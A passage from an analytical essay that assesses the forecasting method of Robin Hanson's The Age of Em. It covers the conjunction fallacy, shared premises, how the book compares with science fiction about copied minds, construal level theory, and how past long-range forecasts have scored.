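Hanson takes another approach, a baseline scenario that describes one future at the center of a cloud of similar ones. Baum quotes him as saying that this approach "seems taboo among many professional futurists today", who he says prefer a modest number of story-like scenarios. Baum accepts that some futurists may dislike single scenarios, but in his experience they are open to many approaches, and he sees no reason for them to reject this one. Neither man counts how many futurists use or reject single scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations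 later gave Baum some support when its researchers drew on Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, a single detailed timeline written in 2021.

Baum also notes that Hanson discusses variations on his central scenario only briefly, near the end of the book. Readers therefore get that scenario in great detail but have to work out most of the variations themselves.

### Why detail is persuasive

If a scenario contains 20 independent details and each is 90% likely, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Every added detail lowers the chance further. Yet people often find a story more believable when it has more detail.

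In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to 142 students. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Statistical training reduced the mistake but did not eliminate it. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made it on a version with a rating scale. Physicians made it 91% of the time on average when they ranked a patient's likely symptoms, despite knowing the subject.

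Professional forecasters have also judged a detailed scenario more likely than one of its parts. At a 1982 congress on forecasting, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. The average estimate was 0.14%. A second group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and averaged 0.47%, more than three times as high. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a forum post that applies the result to futurists, points out that each group saw only one version, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion".

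The invasion made the suspension easier to believe because it supplied a cause. In another experiment, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's heart attack with the age of a second, unrelated man, the share fell to 29%. Hanson's scenario is full of causal links. Fast minds explain small bodies, for example, and cheap copies explain spurs. These links are good reasons to expect the details to occur together, but they can also make the whole story feel more probable than any part of it. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

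### When details share a premise

The 12% figure, which treats the 20 details as independent, is too low for Hanson's scenario if his details depend on the same few premises. Suppose all 20 need one premise that is 92% likely. If it holds, each detail is about 97.8% likely, and if it fails, they are all false. Each detail is still 90% likely overall, but the chance that all 20 are true rises to about 59%, assuming the details are independent once the premise holds.

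| | All 20 true | At least 15 true | None true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent details | 12% | 99% | Almost 0% |
| Details that need one shared premise | 59% | 92% | 8% |

When forecasts share a premise, they are much more likely to all be right, but there is also a real chance that they are all wrong. Critics of a scenario like this should therefore spend most of their effort on its premises. The Washington Monthly reviewer does this, tracing Hanson's arguments to the idea that societies evolve and that evolution quickly finds globally efficient solutions. The reviewer calls this combination implausible, though common among economists who like evolutionary arguments. If it is wrong, Hanson's forecasts about prediction markets and other efficient institutions could all fail. His forecast that fast ems will rarely travel would survive, because it depends on their speed.

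Kulveit criticizes economists' forecasts about advanced AI by multiplying probabilities. He imagines an analysis that takes the usual view on ten questions, any of which could reverse the result. If the usual view has a 60% chance of being right on each question, its chance of being right on all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%.

This calculation also assumes independence. Secure property, stable preferences and an economy that serves human consumers might all depend on whether people keep control of their governments. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that they do, in which case each of the ten usual views is independently 90% likely to be right, and that otherwise all ten are wrong. Each view is still 60% likely overall, but the chance that all ten are right rises to 23%. Assumptions can also conflict, which makes them less likely to all be right, as when economists assume that anyone can copy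 AI but still rely on comparative advantage to protect human wages.

The analysis can reach a true conclusion despite mistakes, because mistakes can cancel out, so neither 0.6% nor 23% is the probability that its conclusion is true. If each independent mistake reversed a yes-or-no answer, a second mistake would reverse it back. With ten questions and a 60% chance of getting each one right, the final answer would be right almost exactly half the time. Kulveit's arithmetic therefore shows that such an analysis would be no better than a coin toss, but not that its conclusion is almost certainly false.

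### Hanson's own odds

Hanson puts the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand. A scenario with just 66 independent details, each 90% likely, would be about that improbable, and his book contains hundreds of details. But he expects his analysis to help with similar scenarios too, and to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, or at least 10% without assuming that they do. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander judges from these figures that Hanson is not explicitly overconfident, but still finds it weird that Hanson spends two pages on how people of the far future might swear.

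The two percentages give a hint of how likely Hanson thought his assumptions were. If P is their probability and u is the share of situations that the analysis informs when they fail, then

0.10 = 0.30 × P + u × (1 − P).

If the book is useless when the assumptions fail, u is zero and P is one third. If it is useful in 5% of those situations, P is 20%. But Hanson gave both percentages as minimums, so these values of P are only a rough guide. If the true percentages were 30% and 20%, for example, P could be as high as two thirds.

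Trained AI has since arrived first, so a reader might now give the assumptions a probability of 5%. Futures that fit them would contribute only 1.5 of the 10 percentage points. To make up the rest, the book would have to be useful in about 9% of the futures where its assumptions fail. Hanson's overall claim would depend almost entirely on arguments that also apply to trained AI, such as the one about wages.

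"Usefully informed" is harder to define. A future situation could be a whole possible world or a single decision within one. Counting true sentences would be a poor test, since trivial ones would count as much as important ones, and Caplan and Hanson could not agree on a score for the same five pages. A better test would compare the predictions of people who had read the book with those of similar people who had not.

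One common measure for this is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the probability someone gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Suppose 70% of the book's claims turn out to be true. A reader who gives each claim a probability of 70% scores

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

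A reader who finds the detail so convincing that she gives each claim 90% scores

0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

The second reader does no better than someone who knows nothing, even though most of what she read was true. A detailed scenario's usefulness therefore depends partly on how much its readers trust it, and the conjunction fallacy can lead them to trust it too much.

A scenario can also improve a decision without coming true. Someone who read Hanson's forecast of falling wages and bought shares could benefit in an economy run by trained AI, even if nobody ever made an em.

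### What the detail is good for

Details can expose contradictions, such as the retired em earning 1% interest in an economy that doubles every month. A writer who predicted only that ems would save for old age would have missed this problem. But consistency is only weak evidence that a scenario is right, because many scenarios that contradict each other are internally consistent.

Details also give critics specific claims to dispute. Caplan could open the book at random and object to particular sentences, which he could not have done if it had only forecast that ems would "transform society".

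Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* argues that detail also has a psychological benefit. People tend to imagine the distant future as a neat utopia or dystopia with little detail. A close description makes them think about it as if it were near, so responding to it feels more urgent. The closest comparison to *The Age of Em* he knows is Eric Drexler's worked example of nanotechnology. But the vividness that makes readers take a scenario seriously can also make them overestimate its probability.

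### Looking for the smallest change

Analysts can vary a baseline scenario, and of the scenario's benefits, this one depends least on whether the baseline is right. Sandberg suggests first varying the numbers within plausible limits to learn which results are robust, then looking for the smallest change in the assumptions that would radically change the outcome. For instance, he asks what it would take to make lives precious, or to make change slow.

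The cost of making a copy is a good place to start. Hanson treats copying as very cheap, but a license fee, a tax or the time it takes to load a mind could add to its cost. In the earlier wage example, hardware costs \$2 an hour and each em works 10,000 hours. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, so an hour of a spur's time, at \$2, replaces \$4 to \$6 of ordinary work and saves the employer \$2 to \$4. The table leaves out the small cost of training.

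| Cost of making one copy | Added hourly cost for a 10,000-hour career | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| \$0 | \$0 | Employers use hour-long spurs, and the wage is about \$2 |
| \$4 | \$0.0004 | Hour-long spurs no longer save money, and the wage is still about \$2 |
| \$20,000 | \$2 | The wage is about \$4 |
| \$1 million | \$100 | The wage is about \$102, and losing a worker is very expensive |

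A charge of \$4 per copy would be enough to end hour-long spurs. Employers would make longer-lasting copies instead, and Hanson's prediction that most ems at any moment are spurs could fail. Wages would hardly change, because doubling them would take a charge 5,000 times as high. The forecast of subsistence wages is therefore much more robust to copying charges than the forecast of very short lives.

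Lives would still not be precious to employers at \$4 a copy, because they could cheaply replace any em from a saved version. That would change only if a copy cost about as much as training a new worker. A legislature that wanted to prevent very short lives could therefore try a small fee before attempting to raise wages, although employers could evade the fee by hiding copies.

### When an "if" becomes a "when"

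Some critics object to starting from such an assumption at all. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticizes ethicists who begin with a technology that might be possible and end with a problem that seems to demand attention now. Their arguments first present the technology as merely possible, then treat it as inevitable. For example, he thinks it is fair to ask whether withholding immortality would be like murder if we could ever grant it, but unfair to conclude that anyone who doubts life-extension research today is an accomplice to murder. He adds that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to implausible futures neglect technologies already in use.

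Sandberg thinks Hanson's book looks a bit too much like this, because it does so little to show that brain emulation is plausible. Hanson can reply that he reminds readers of the "if" by stating his odds. But he gives the odds in a few sentences and then spends hundreds of pages describing what ems do, so a reader can easily forget the condition by the chapter on cities.

The objection that attention is too scarce to spend on ems is weaker. Whether a possible future deserves attention depends on how likely it is, how much is at stake, and how much early thought would help. The subject would get its fair share of attention even if only a few people studied it. Waiting for problems to appear would also be risky if the em era lasted only a year or two.

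Nordmann's own examples show how hard it is to tell which futures are incredible. His 2007 list included the worry that machines might act so independently that criminal law would need to change. By 2026, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib were working out which AI a court should punish. He also criticized Nick Bostrom for arguing that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050, which now looks like good advice. But his list also included molecular manufacturing that brings global abundance, which nobody has built in the nineteen years since.

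Nordmann does not object to improbable scenarios as thought experiments, as long as nobody presents them as foresight. He would base real extrapolations on what researchers are already paid to do. Trained AI easily passes that test today, while brain emulation barely does because so few people work on it. His objection applies most clearly to Hanson's proposal to subsidize the technologies behind ems. A description of em society can be useful even if ems never arrive, but money spent to bring them sooner would then be largely wasted.

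## How the method differs from science fiction

Nordmann's exception for thought experiments would cover science fiction. Novelists have written about copied minds for decades, and few readers mistake their plots for forecasts. Hanson starts from the same premise. He told Fitch that brain emulation is a standard assumption in science fiction, and that his book is unusual in applying equally standard social science to that assumption.

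### What each has to satisfy

On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson described the book as science fiction except that "there's no plot, and there's no characters, and it all makes sense". A novelist needs characters whom readers care about, a conflict, and a world familiar enough to follow, and can drop a point about wages if it slows the story. Hanson doesn't have to entertain anyone, but he can't drop such a point, because his later claims may depend on it. He should also be able to say which premise and which finding each claim comes from.

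Hanson wanted the book to read like a history text or a business casebook. He told Fitch that economic historians try to describe all aspects of a place and time, and use theory to guess at what the documents leave out. He does the same with fewer documents. The reasoning is similar, but historians' guesses are easier to check, since a newly found account book can show that one was wrong.

The two kinds of writing also differ in purpose. Many novelists describe terrible futures as warnings. In a passage that Caplan quotes in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Hanson says he looks first for what will probably happen if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. He thinks this breaks a taboo that lets people discuss a society's failure to solve a problem in order to scare others into trying harder, but not to work out what would follow.

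In the same post, Caplan calls the book "hard social science fiction", a term he thinks the economist Alex Tabarrok coined. Hard science fiction writers try to keep their stories consistent with the known laws of physics, and Hanson tries to respect those of social science as well. Caplan meant the term as praise, though he also complained of "overconfident claims that range from speculative to insane".

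In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson complained that hard science fiction often combines reasonable physics with "laughable economic assumptions", while economists who look more than a few years ahead ignore specific technologies. In a 1999 mailing list message, he blamed readers more than authors. He argued that the public will take a physicist's word that there are eleven dimensions but treats an economist's claim about price limits as controversial, so an author who wanted to include a speculative economic effect would have to stop the story to defend it.

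The label suits some parts of the book better than others. Readers can check Hanson's claim about signal delays with a calculation, just as they could check whether a fictional starship carries enough fuel. But no law comparable to those of physics implies that poor ems will be religious.

### A singer inside a doll

Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show that about a third of the episodes of *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology, had included brain emulations. Usually an emulation does one small thing and the rest of the world stays familiar. His example was "Rachel, Jack and Ashley Too" (2019), in which a company copies a pop singer's mind and sells the copies to fans inside talking dolls. A doll chats with its owner and advises her on her hair and clothes, but her family, school and town look much like those of 2019.

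Hanson agrees that somebody might sell such a doll, but he objects that nobody in the episode uses the technology for anything else. If copies are cheap enough to be toys, he argues, "they're cheap enough to do everything".

Some invented figures illustrate how large the gap is. Suppose a doll costs \$200 to make, lasts two years and uses 50 watts at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Two years is 17,520 hours, so the hardware costs about 1.1 cents an hour and the electricity 1 cent. Suppose an accounting firm then spends \$10 million scanning and preparing one good accountant, and makes 100,000 copies. That adds \$100 per copy, or 0.6 cents an hour. The firm can run each copy for less than 3 cents an hour, while a human accountant might cost \$40 an hour. Its rivals would have to do the same or lose their clients, and the argument about falling wages would then apply to accountants.

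Hanson told Jim Rutt that if copied minds, or ems, were the best workers for a substantial fraction of tasks, something like his scenario would happen in those tasks, and other software would do the rest.

Hanson describes an equilibrium, so his argument doesn't rule out an episode set in the first few months, before employers realize that copies can do their employees' jobs. But the doll company has its own accountants and engineers, and would be among the first to notice. The writers could also have added a law that bans copies from working, but a law that protected nearly everyone's job would be among the most important in that world, and the characters would surely have heard of it.

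The plot has a smaller version of the same problem. The singer's aunt, who manages her, drugs her into a coma and uses a machine to extract new songs from her brain. Teenagers have thousands of copies of the same songwriter in their bedrooms, but the aunt never thinks of putting one to work. The writers had a good dramatic reason for this, since two teenage sisters can rescue a woman in a coma but couldn't solve a problem affecting a whole labor market.

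### Fiction that follows the consequences

Some authors have taken the premise further. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), software copies of people buy computing power on a world market. Even the richest copies run seventeen times slower than a living human, and poorer ones run slower still. The price of hardware therefore determines how fast a mind can run, a mechanism Hanson also uses for retired ems.

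Egan says little about copies as workers. This is reasonable while computers are so slow that an employer would wait seventeen hours for an hour's work. But if computers doubled in speed every two years, copies would catch up with humans in a little over eight years and could start competing for jobs. Instead of exploring this, Egan turns to a scheme for running minds in a universe that needs no computers.

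The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, takes the form of an encyclopedia article about the first usable scan of a human brain. A court has ruled that the man scanned cannot control what others do with it. Operators all over the world start copies of him and put them to work. A copy cooperates best when they tell it the year is 2033, because it then believes it is a pioneer in an exciting new field. Over the decades, the scan becomes less useful as language and the world change.

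The mechanism in the story is selection by owners, who choose a mind that is easy to put to work and restart it from a saved state before it learns enough to refuse. Caplan and Shulman reached similar conclusions by argument. The story leaves out nearly all of the economy around the copy. It describes which tasks the copy suits, but not what became of the people who used to do them or whether a better-treated copy would have done more.

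Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) has the broadest scope. It follows three generations of a family from a world of clever start-ups to one where the descendants of automated companies dismantle the inner planets to build computers. Stross applies selection to companies as well as to minds. The fastest competitors win, and eventually unmodified humans can no longer take part in the economy, which the characters call Economics 2.0.

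Marszalski's *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* contrasts Stross's novel with older economic thought, which assumed that production serves the needs of biological humans. Kulveit objected to much the same assumption in standard models. Stross doesn't explain how prices or contracts work in Economics 2.0, because no human character can understand it. A novelist can leave the new economy unexplained and show only its effects on a family, but Hanson's subject is the economy itself, which is one reason he assumes that ems stay so human.

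### Near and far thinking

Hanson uses construal level theory, a psychological theory, to explain why imagined futures tend to be simple and moralized. *Temporal Construal*, by Trope and Liberman, describes it as a theory of how distance in time changes the way people picture events. People picture a wedding a year away as a celebration of love, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. Psychologists later extended the theory to events that are far away in space, happen to strangers or are unlikely.

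Hanson shortens this to "near" and "far" thinking. In *Near-Far Summary*, he writes that each far aspect of a thing brings other far aspects to mind. He told Fitch that people in the abstract, far mode are more gullible and hold basic moral principles more firmly, with fewer exceptions. Because the distant future offers few concrete details, people think about it in this mode and drift into wishful thinking. Working out details should push them back toward the near mode and make them pay more attention to practical limits.

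Most of the main experiments use a questionnaire that offers two descriptions of an action, one saying how it is done and the other why. Locking a door, for instance, can be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". Choosing more "why" descriptions counts as thinking more abstractly. In a 1998 study, Liberman and Trope found that people chose more of them when they imagined the actions happening next year instead of tomorrow. In 2006, Kentaro Fujita and colleagues found a similar effect when students imagined helping a friend move into an apartment across the country instead of nearby.

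In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments and adapted them to the other two kinds of distance. They tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Kind of distance | Original d | New d |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
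| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | No direct original | 0.03 |
| Social | No direct original | −0.27 |

With a d of 0.92, the average person in the distant group would score higher than about 82% of the near group. With a d of 0.08, the figure is 53%, close to the 50% expected with no effect. The social result was in the opposite direction from the prediction, but it disappeared when Calderon and colleagues corrected for the more positive tone of the more abstract answers.

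Earlier evidence was mixed. A 2015 meta-analysis found a medium-sized effect across the published studies, but a later reanalysis, which corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, put the effect on abstraction near zero. Defenders of the theory responded to the new experiments in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They blame inattentive participants, poor translations, and weak or confusing instructions. They also report a reanalysis and a new experiment that found an effect of time.

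Hanson's explanation also requires that abstract thinking make people more moralistic and more gullible, which these experiments did not test, and a year's delay is a poor substitute for a century. So construal level theory currently gives his explanation little support. Imagined futures could be simple and moralized for other reasons. For example, readers like to know whom to root for, and nobody can check the author's facts. Hanson's advice to work out the details doesn't depend on the theory, because mistakes are easier to find in a detailed claim, whether or not the detail changes how readers think.

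### What a story can show

Hanson recognizes that vivid detail can make a story's premise seem likelier than it is. He told Fitch that he guards against this by almost never combining several uncertain details to reach a further conclusion, so a reader can reject most of them without losing the rest of the book. This is true of the details about swearing, but not of the typical em's speed, because much of the book depends on it.

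Fiction can do some things better. Hanson can calculate what an em earns and how long it works, but a reader learns more from "Lena" about what it might be like to wake up cheerful and ambitious for the ten-thousandth time. Hanson seems to feel the need for fiction himself. He keeps a long file of plot and character fragments set in the em world, which he says help make it vivid to him, though he doesn't think he has the skill to write the stories.

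Stories are also good at finding ways for people to resist and for others to break their resistance. In "White Christmas", a 2014 episode of *Black Mirror*, a copy of a woman refuses to run the original woman's house. The technician speeds her up so that she spends six months alone with nothing to do while a few moments pass for him, and she then gives in.

That scene is relevant to Hanson's argument that slavery would be barely profitable. In the earlier example, slavery saved an owner only 6 cents an hour on an em whose hardware cost \$2 an hour. If running costs rise in proportion to speed, six subjective months cost the same at any speed: 4,380 hours at \$2, or \$8,760. Spread over a career of 10,000 hours, breaking one em would cost 88 cents an hour, far more than the 6 cents saved. But the owner could break her once and then copy her. With a thousand copies, the cost falls to less than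 a tenth of a cent an hour. Cheap copying therefore removes much of the cost of coercion, though frightened workers might still produce too little for slavery to be profitable. The screenwriter thought of a mechanism that researchers would not find by studying human workers, and arithmetic like Hanson's can be used to work out when it would matter.

Fiction can also include accidents. In *Permutation City*, a project to control the weather starts buying up computing power, which threatens copies (uploaded people) who can't pay more. An economist can use equilibrium analysis to estimate the price of computing power after manufacturers have built more computers, but the method is much less useful for predicting which copies would stop running in the meantime.

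### A bias toward orderly markets

Hanson's book may follow a plot convention, as science fiction often does. Henry Farrell, a political scientist who reviewed it for Washington Monthly, argues that it describes the future as an economist would, with markets in charge and hierarchy either serving them or pushed aside. He also finds it unclear whether the ems are free or enslaved. Hanson sometimes seems to say that ems could detect and refuse enslavement, and at other times that whether they are enslaved makes little difference to his forecasts.

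Farrell offers Hannu Rajaniemi's novels as a rival extrapolation. Their solar system is full of copied minds called gogols. The techniques that make gogols can also reshape and break them, so their owners build vast hierarchies of exploitation. The plots are mostly heists that have little to do with this background. Farrell has mixed feelings about that as fiction, but he thinks it makes the society more useful as a forecast, since Rajaniemi didn't have to change it to fit the story.

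Hanson's scenario relies more heavily on markets than his tools require. Farrell mentions a model by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in which people take what they want from anyone weaker. Suppose three ems want three computers and rank them in the same order. The strongest takes the best, the next takes the second best, and the weakest gets what is left. This is an equilibrium because nobody can take anything better, and it is efficient because no one can gain unless someone else loses. It involves no prices or contracts. An economist who looks for an equilibrium will therefore find markets only after assuming that somebody enforces property rights.

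Hanson would reply that he makes this assumption openly. He told Fitch that competition with little regulation is a simplification, and compared it to looking for lost keys under the lamppost because that is where theorists can see. He also denies recommending the result. His scenario also contains plenty of hierarchy. He expects larger organizations, more obedient workers and a few hundred types of people who fill most jobs. In his chapter summaries, he adds strong central rulers, classes based on speed, and coalitions of clans that lobby at great expense.

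The reply answers the charge that he ignores power, but most of the power he describes is exercised within firms, clans and cities that respect one another's property. A simplification that an author keeps for hundreds of pages limits what can happen, much as a genre does. The obvious way to relax this one is to allow mind theft. If thieves could easily steal and retrain ems, signal delays and hardware costs would not change, but wages, retirement savings and agreements between clans would matter only to ems that somebody could protect.

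Farrell goes further and calls the differences between Hanson's work and good science fiction "nugatory". He doubts that social scientists can make specific predictions at all, so he thinks both kinds of writing end up widening our sense of what might happen. Even if he is right about prediction, criticism affects the two differently. If a critic shows that ems would not need to live near each other, Hanson has a reason to withdraw his prediction of large cities and whatever he derived from it. Showing that the aunt should have put a doll to work exposes a hole in the plot but leaves the episode about as good as it was before.

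## How past forecasts of distant societies turned out

Nobody can yet check Hanson's forecast of em society against events, although his forecast that emulations would come before human-level AI already looks wrong. In a passage quoted on Slate Star Codex, he insists that "it is possible to forecast the future". His evidence comes from other people's forecasts, including a magazine article from 1900, a book from 1967 and a collection of about a thousand technology forecasts. All three are weaker evidence than his summary suggests.

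### A magazine's view of the year 2000

Hanson credits the engineer John Watkins with a good forecast of many basic features of society a century ahead. Watkins relied mostly on other people's opinions. He told readers of the *Ladies' Home Journal* in *What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years* (1900) that he had asked experts at the country's greatest institutions of science and learning about their own fields and transcribed their answers.

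The article has 28 headed paragraphs, and Alexander judges only eight of the predictions even somewhat correct. The Saturday Evening Post (2011) was more generous, calling some of the misses only partly wrong. Scores can differ this much because most paragraphs contain several claims. In the one on medicine, Watkins predicted that doctors would drive drugs through the skin with electric current, which was mostly wrong, and that they would photograph a beating heart with invisible rays, which was right. The Post also mocks his prediction that hot meals would reach homes through pneumatic tubes, but its quotation omits the next words, "or automobile wagons", which make it a description of takeaway delivery.

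Even the population forecast is hard to score. Watkins expected 350 to 500 million people in "America and its possessions". The Post compares this with the 2000 US population of 280 million and calls it high. But Watkins also expected Mexico, Nicaragua and many South American republics to join the Union. Adding Mexico's roughly 100 million people brings the total into his range, and adding Brazil's population as well brings it above 500 million.

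Watkins did best on communications. He foresaw color photographs sent by wire, live pictures from other continents and wireless telephones that span the world. He did much worse on how people would live, predicting that building in city blocks would be illegal and that anyone unable to walk ten miles would count as a weakling. In a single sentence, he correctly predicted that a husband in the middle of the Atlantic could call his wife, but pictured her still "sitting in her boudoir in Chicago".

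### *The Year 2000*

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of eight experts score the list. Each expert rated every forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), as described in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016). About 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or lower, the threshold for counting as accurate. Pervasive business use of computers was among the best forecasts, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

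Hanson reports that the book was 80% correct on computing and communication and 50% correct on other technology. The first figure matches Albright's, but Albright puts all the other fields at "less than about 50%". Albright divided the list into nine fields. If computing and communication had an average share, about 11 forecasts, then roughly 9 of the 45 correct forecasts were in that field. That leaves 36 correct out of the other 89, or about 40%.

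Albright attributes the better score to trends that were already visible in 1967, when computers and communications were getting steadily cheaper and more capable. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that forecasters who projected past progress in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles expected too much, and thinks electronics was the only large exception. Some of the predicted innovations, such as Kay's example of the automated grocery store, were possible but unpopular.

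Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident, since they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser rejects the more generous reading that they meant only that each innovation had a good chance. His reason is that they added a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted odds as high as five to one. Those odds imply a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were even more likely.

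Hanson's claim that the book predicted population accurately is better supported. The book forecast about 232 million Americans aged 14 or over in 2000, and census figures imply there were about 225 million.

### A thousand technology forecasts

Hanson cites Charbonneau and others (2013) for his third example, but *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) analyzed an earlier and smaller set. The thousand forecasts seem to come from a 2012 report by the same team for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055. The score therefore excludes vague forecasts and the roughly half of assessable ones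 that the team could not check.

Carie Mullins, who wrote the 2012 report, later studied forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) counts a forecast as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeds if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Forecasts of more than 20 years did about as well as ten-year ones under this rule, but the rule allows a 30-year forecast an error of nine years and a ten-year forecast only three.

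Mullins compared the results with guessing dates at random from a period several decades long, which would succeed 21% of the time.

| Method | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 38 of 78 | 49% |
| Models | 41 of 107 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 128 | 31% |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 58 | 17% |
| Random guess | | 21% |

Mullins concludes that every method beats an uninformed guess, which the table contradicts. Trends, models and scenarios beat the guess comfortably, but expert opinion did not. Mullins tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and mistakenly treated "not significantly worse" as "better".

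Hanson's claim that the thousand forecasts were "significantly more accurate than random" rests on different figures. But Mullins reused tests from the earlier studies, so the claim may have the same weakness for some methods. Doing better than random is also an undemanding test. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds the team's random baselines unconvincing and suggests comparing forecasters with a poll of educated people or a straight line drawn through past data, though few old forecasts come with either.

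Alexander's more basic objection is that Hanson's examples, apart from Watkins's article, are forecasts covering only 10 to 30 years, and most are about a single number or device. Someone can correctly predict the price of solar cells without knowing anything about the people who will buy them.

### Forecasts from social theory

A few economists and sociologists have tried to predict how whole societies would change. Like Hanson, they began with a mechanism and worked out its consequences.

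Thomas Malthus supposed in 1798 that an unchecked population would double every 25 years, while food production could at best grow by a fixed amount in the same time. He calculated that after a century of such growth, Britain's seven million people would become 112 million, with food for only 35 million. He argued that hunger, disease or postponed marriage would always keep the population from outgrowing its food supply, and that most people would therefore stay poor.

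Malthus's theory fits the world before 1800 much better than the period after. Britain had about 37 million people in 1901, and they lived much better than their great-grandparents. Farmers had become more productive, and Britain could pay for imported food with manufactured goods. From the 1870s, British families also got smaller as incomes rose, the opposite of what Malthus had expected.

In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx argued that competition drives each firm to install machines to undercut its rivals. The machines put people out of work, and the unemployed hold down everyone's pay. He concluded that the worker's situation must get worse as capital accumulates, "be his payment high or low". Scholars still argue about whether he expected wages to fall or only to lag behind profits. On the first reading he was clearly wrong, since British real wages rose by more than half between 1850 and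 1900. Machines destroyed some jobs, but they made the remaining workers more productive, and new industries hired those who were displaced. Marx was more successful in predicting that the same competition would produce very large firms.

The easiest of these forecasts to check is John Maynard Keynes's prediction, in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He expected this to come from compound growth through investment and better technology. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, income per head rose 4.4-fold in Britain and fivefold in the United States between 1930 and 2008. At those rates, it would rise 6.6-fold and 7.9-fold over the full century.

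Keynes also expected people this rich to work about fifteen hours a week, mostly to satisfy a lingering need to feel useful. British full-time employees worked about 47 hours a week around 1930 and work about 37 now. With pay 4.4 times as high, someone content with a 1930 standard of living would need to work only about eleven. Keynes assumed that most wants have a limit. He recognized that the desire to be better off than others might not, but he expected it to matter less. He also neglected that taking an hour of leisure means giving up more pay when wages are higher. Kahn made a similar mistake in the 1960s, when he warned that Americans would have a "catastrophic" amount of leisure by 2000.

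In *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973), the sociologist Daniel Bell argued from the same growth in productivity that factories would need fewer workers and that richer people would spend more on services such as health and education. Jobs would therefore move to services, and especially to people with scientific and technical training. He was right. Manufacturing's share of American payroll jobs fell from about 24% in 1973 to about 8% today.

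Because Bell thought theoretical knowledge would be the main source of innovation, he also expected universities and research institutes to replace the business firm as society's central institution, and public planning to gain ground on the market. Within a decade, however, the United States was deregulating airlines, trucking and finance. Knowledge did become more valuable, but firms proved good at buying it. The leading AI laboratories, for example, are companies, and they have hired many of their researchers from universities.

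### Disputes over scoring

Malthus, Marx, Keynes and Bell are famous, so they are a poor sample of forecasters. In 2022 two writers tried to choose forecasters more fairly and reached different conclusions.

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky looked for people who had thought about the future but were not famous for being right, and chose the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The consultancy Arb Research collected about a third of their nonfiction and scored the predictions in it. Of their predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. Karnofsky calls them mediocre as a group, but far from hopeless.

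The blogger Dan Luu scored predictions by futurists on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists for accuracy. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score. Luu found that the worst forecasters applied one big idea to every subject and seldom examined their past mistakes. For contrast, he added some people he remembered as accurate, which he admits could bias the comparison. One was Hanson's critic Bryan Caplan, who scored 100%, mainly by betting against other people's bold claims.

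As Caplan's perfect score illustrates, anyone can get a high percentage by making easy predictions. Arb tried to allow for this by rating how surprising each prediction would have been at the time. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right, while Clarke did slightly better on difficult ones than on the rest. But the people rating difficulty knew how the future had turned out, so they may have underestimated how surprising something like a mobile phone would have seemed.

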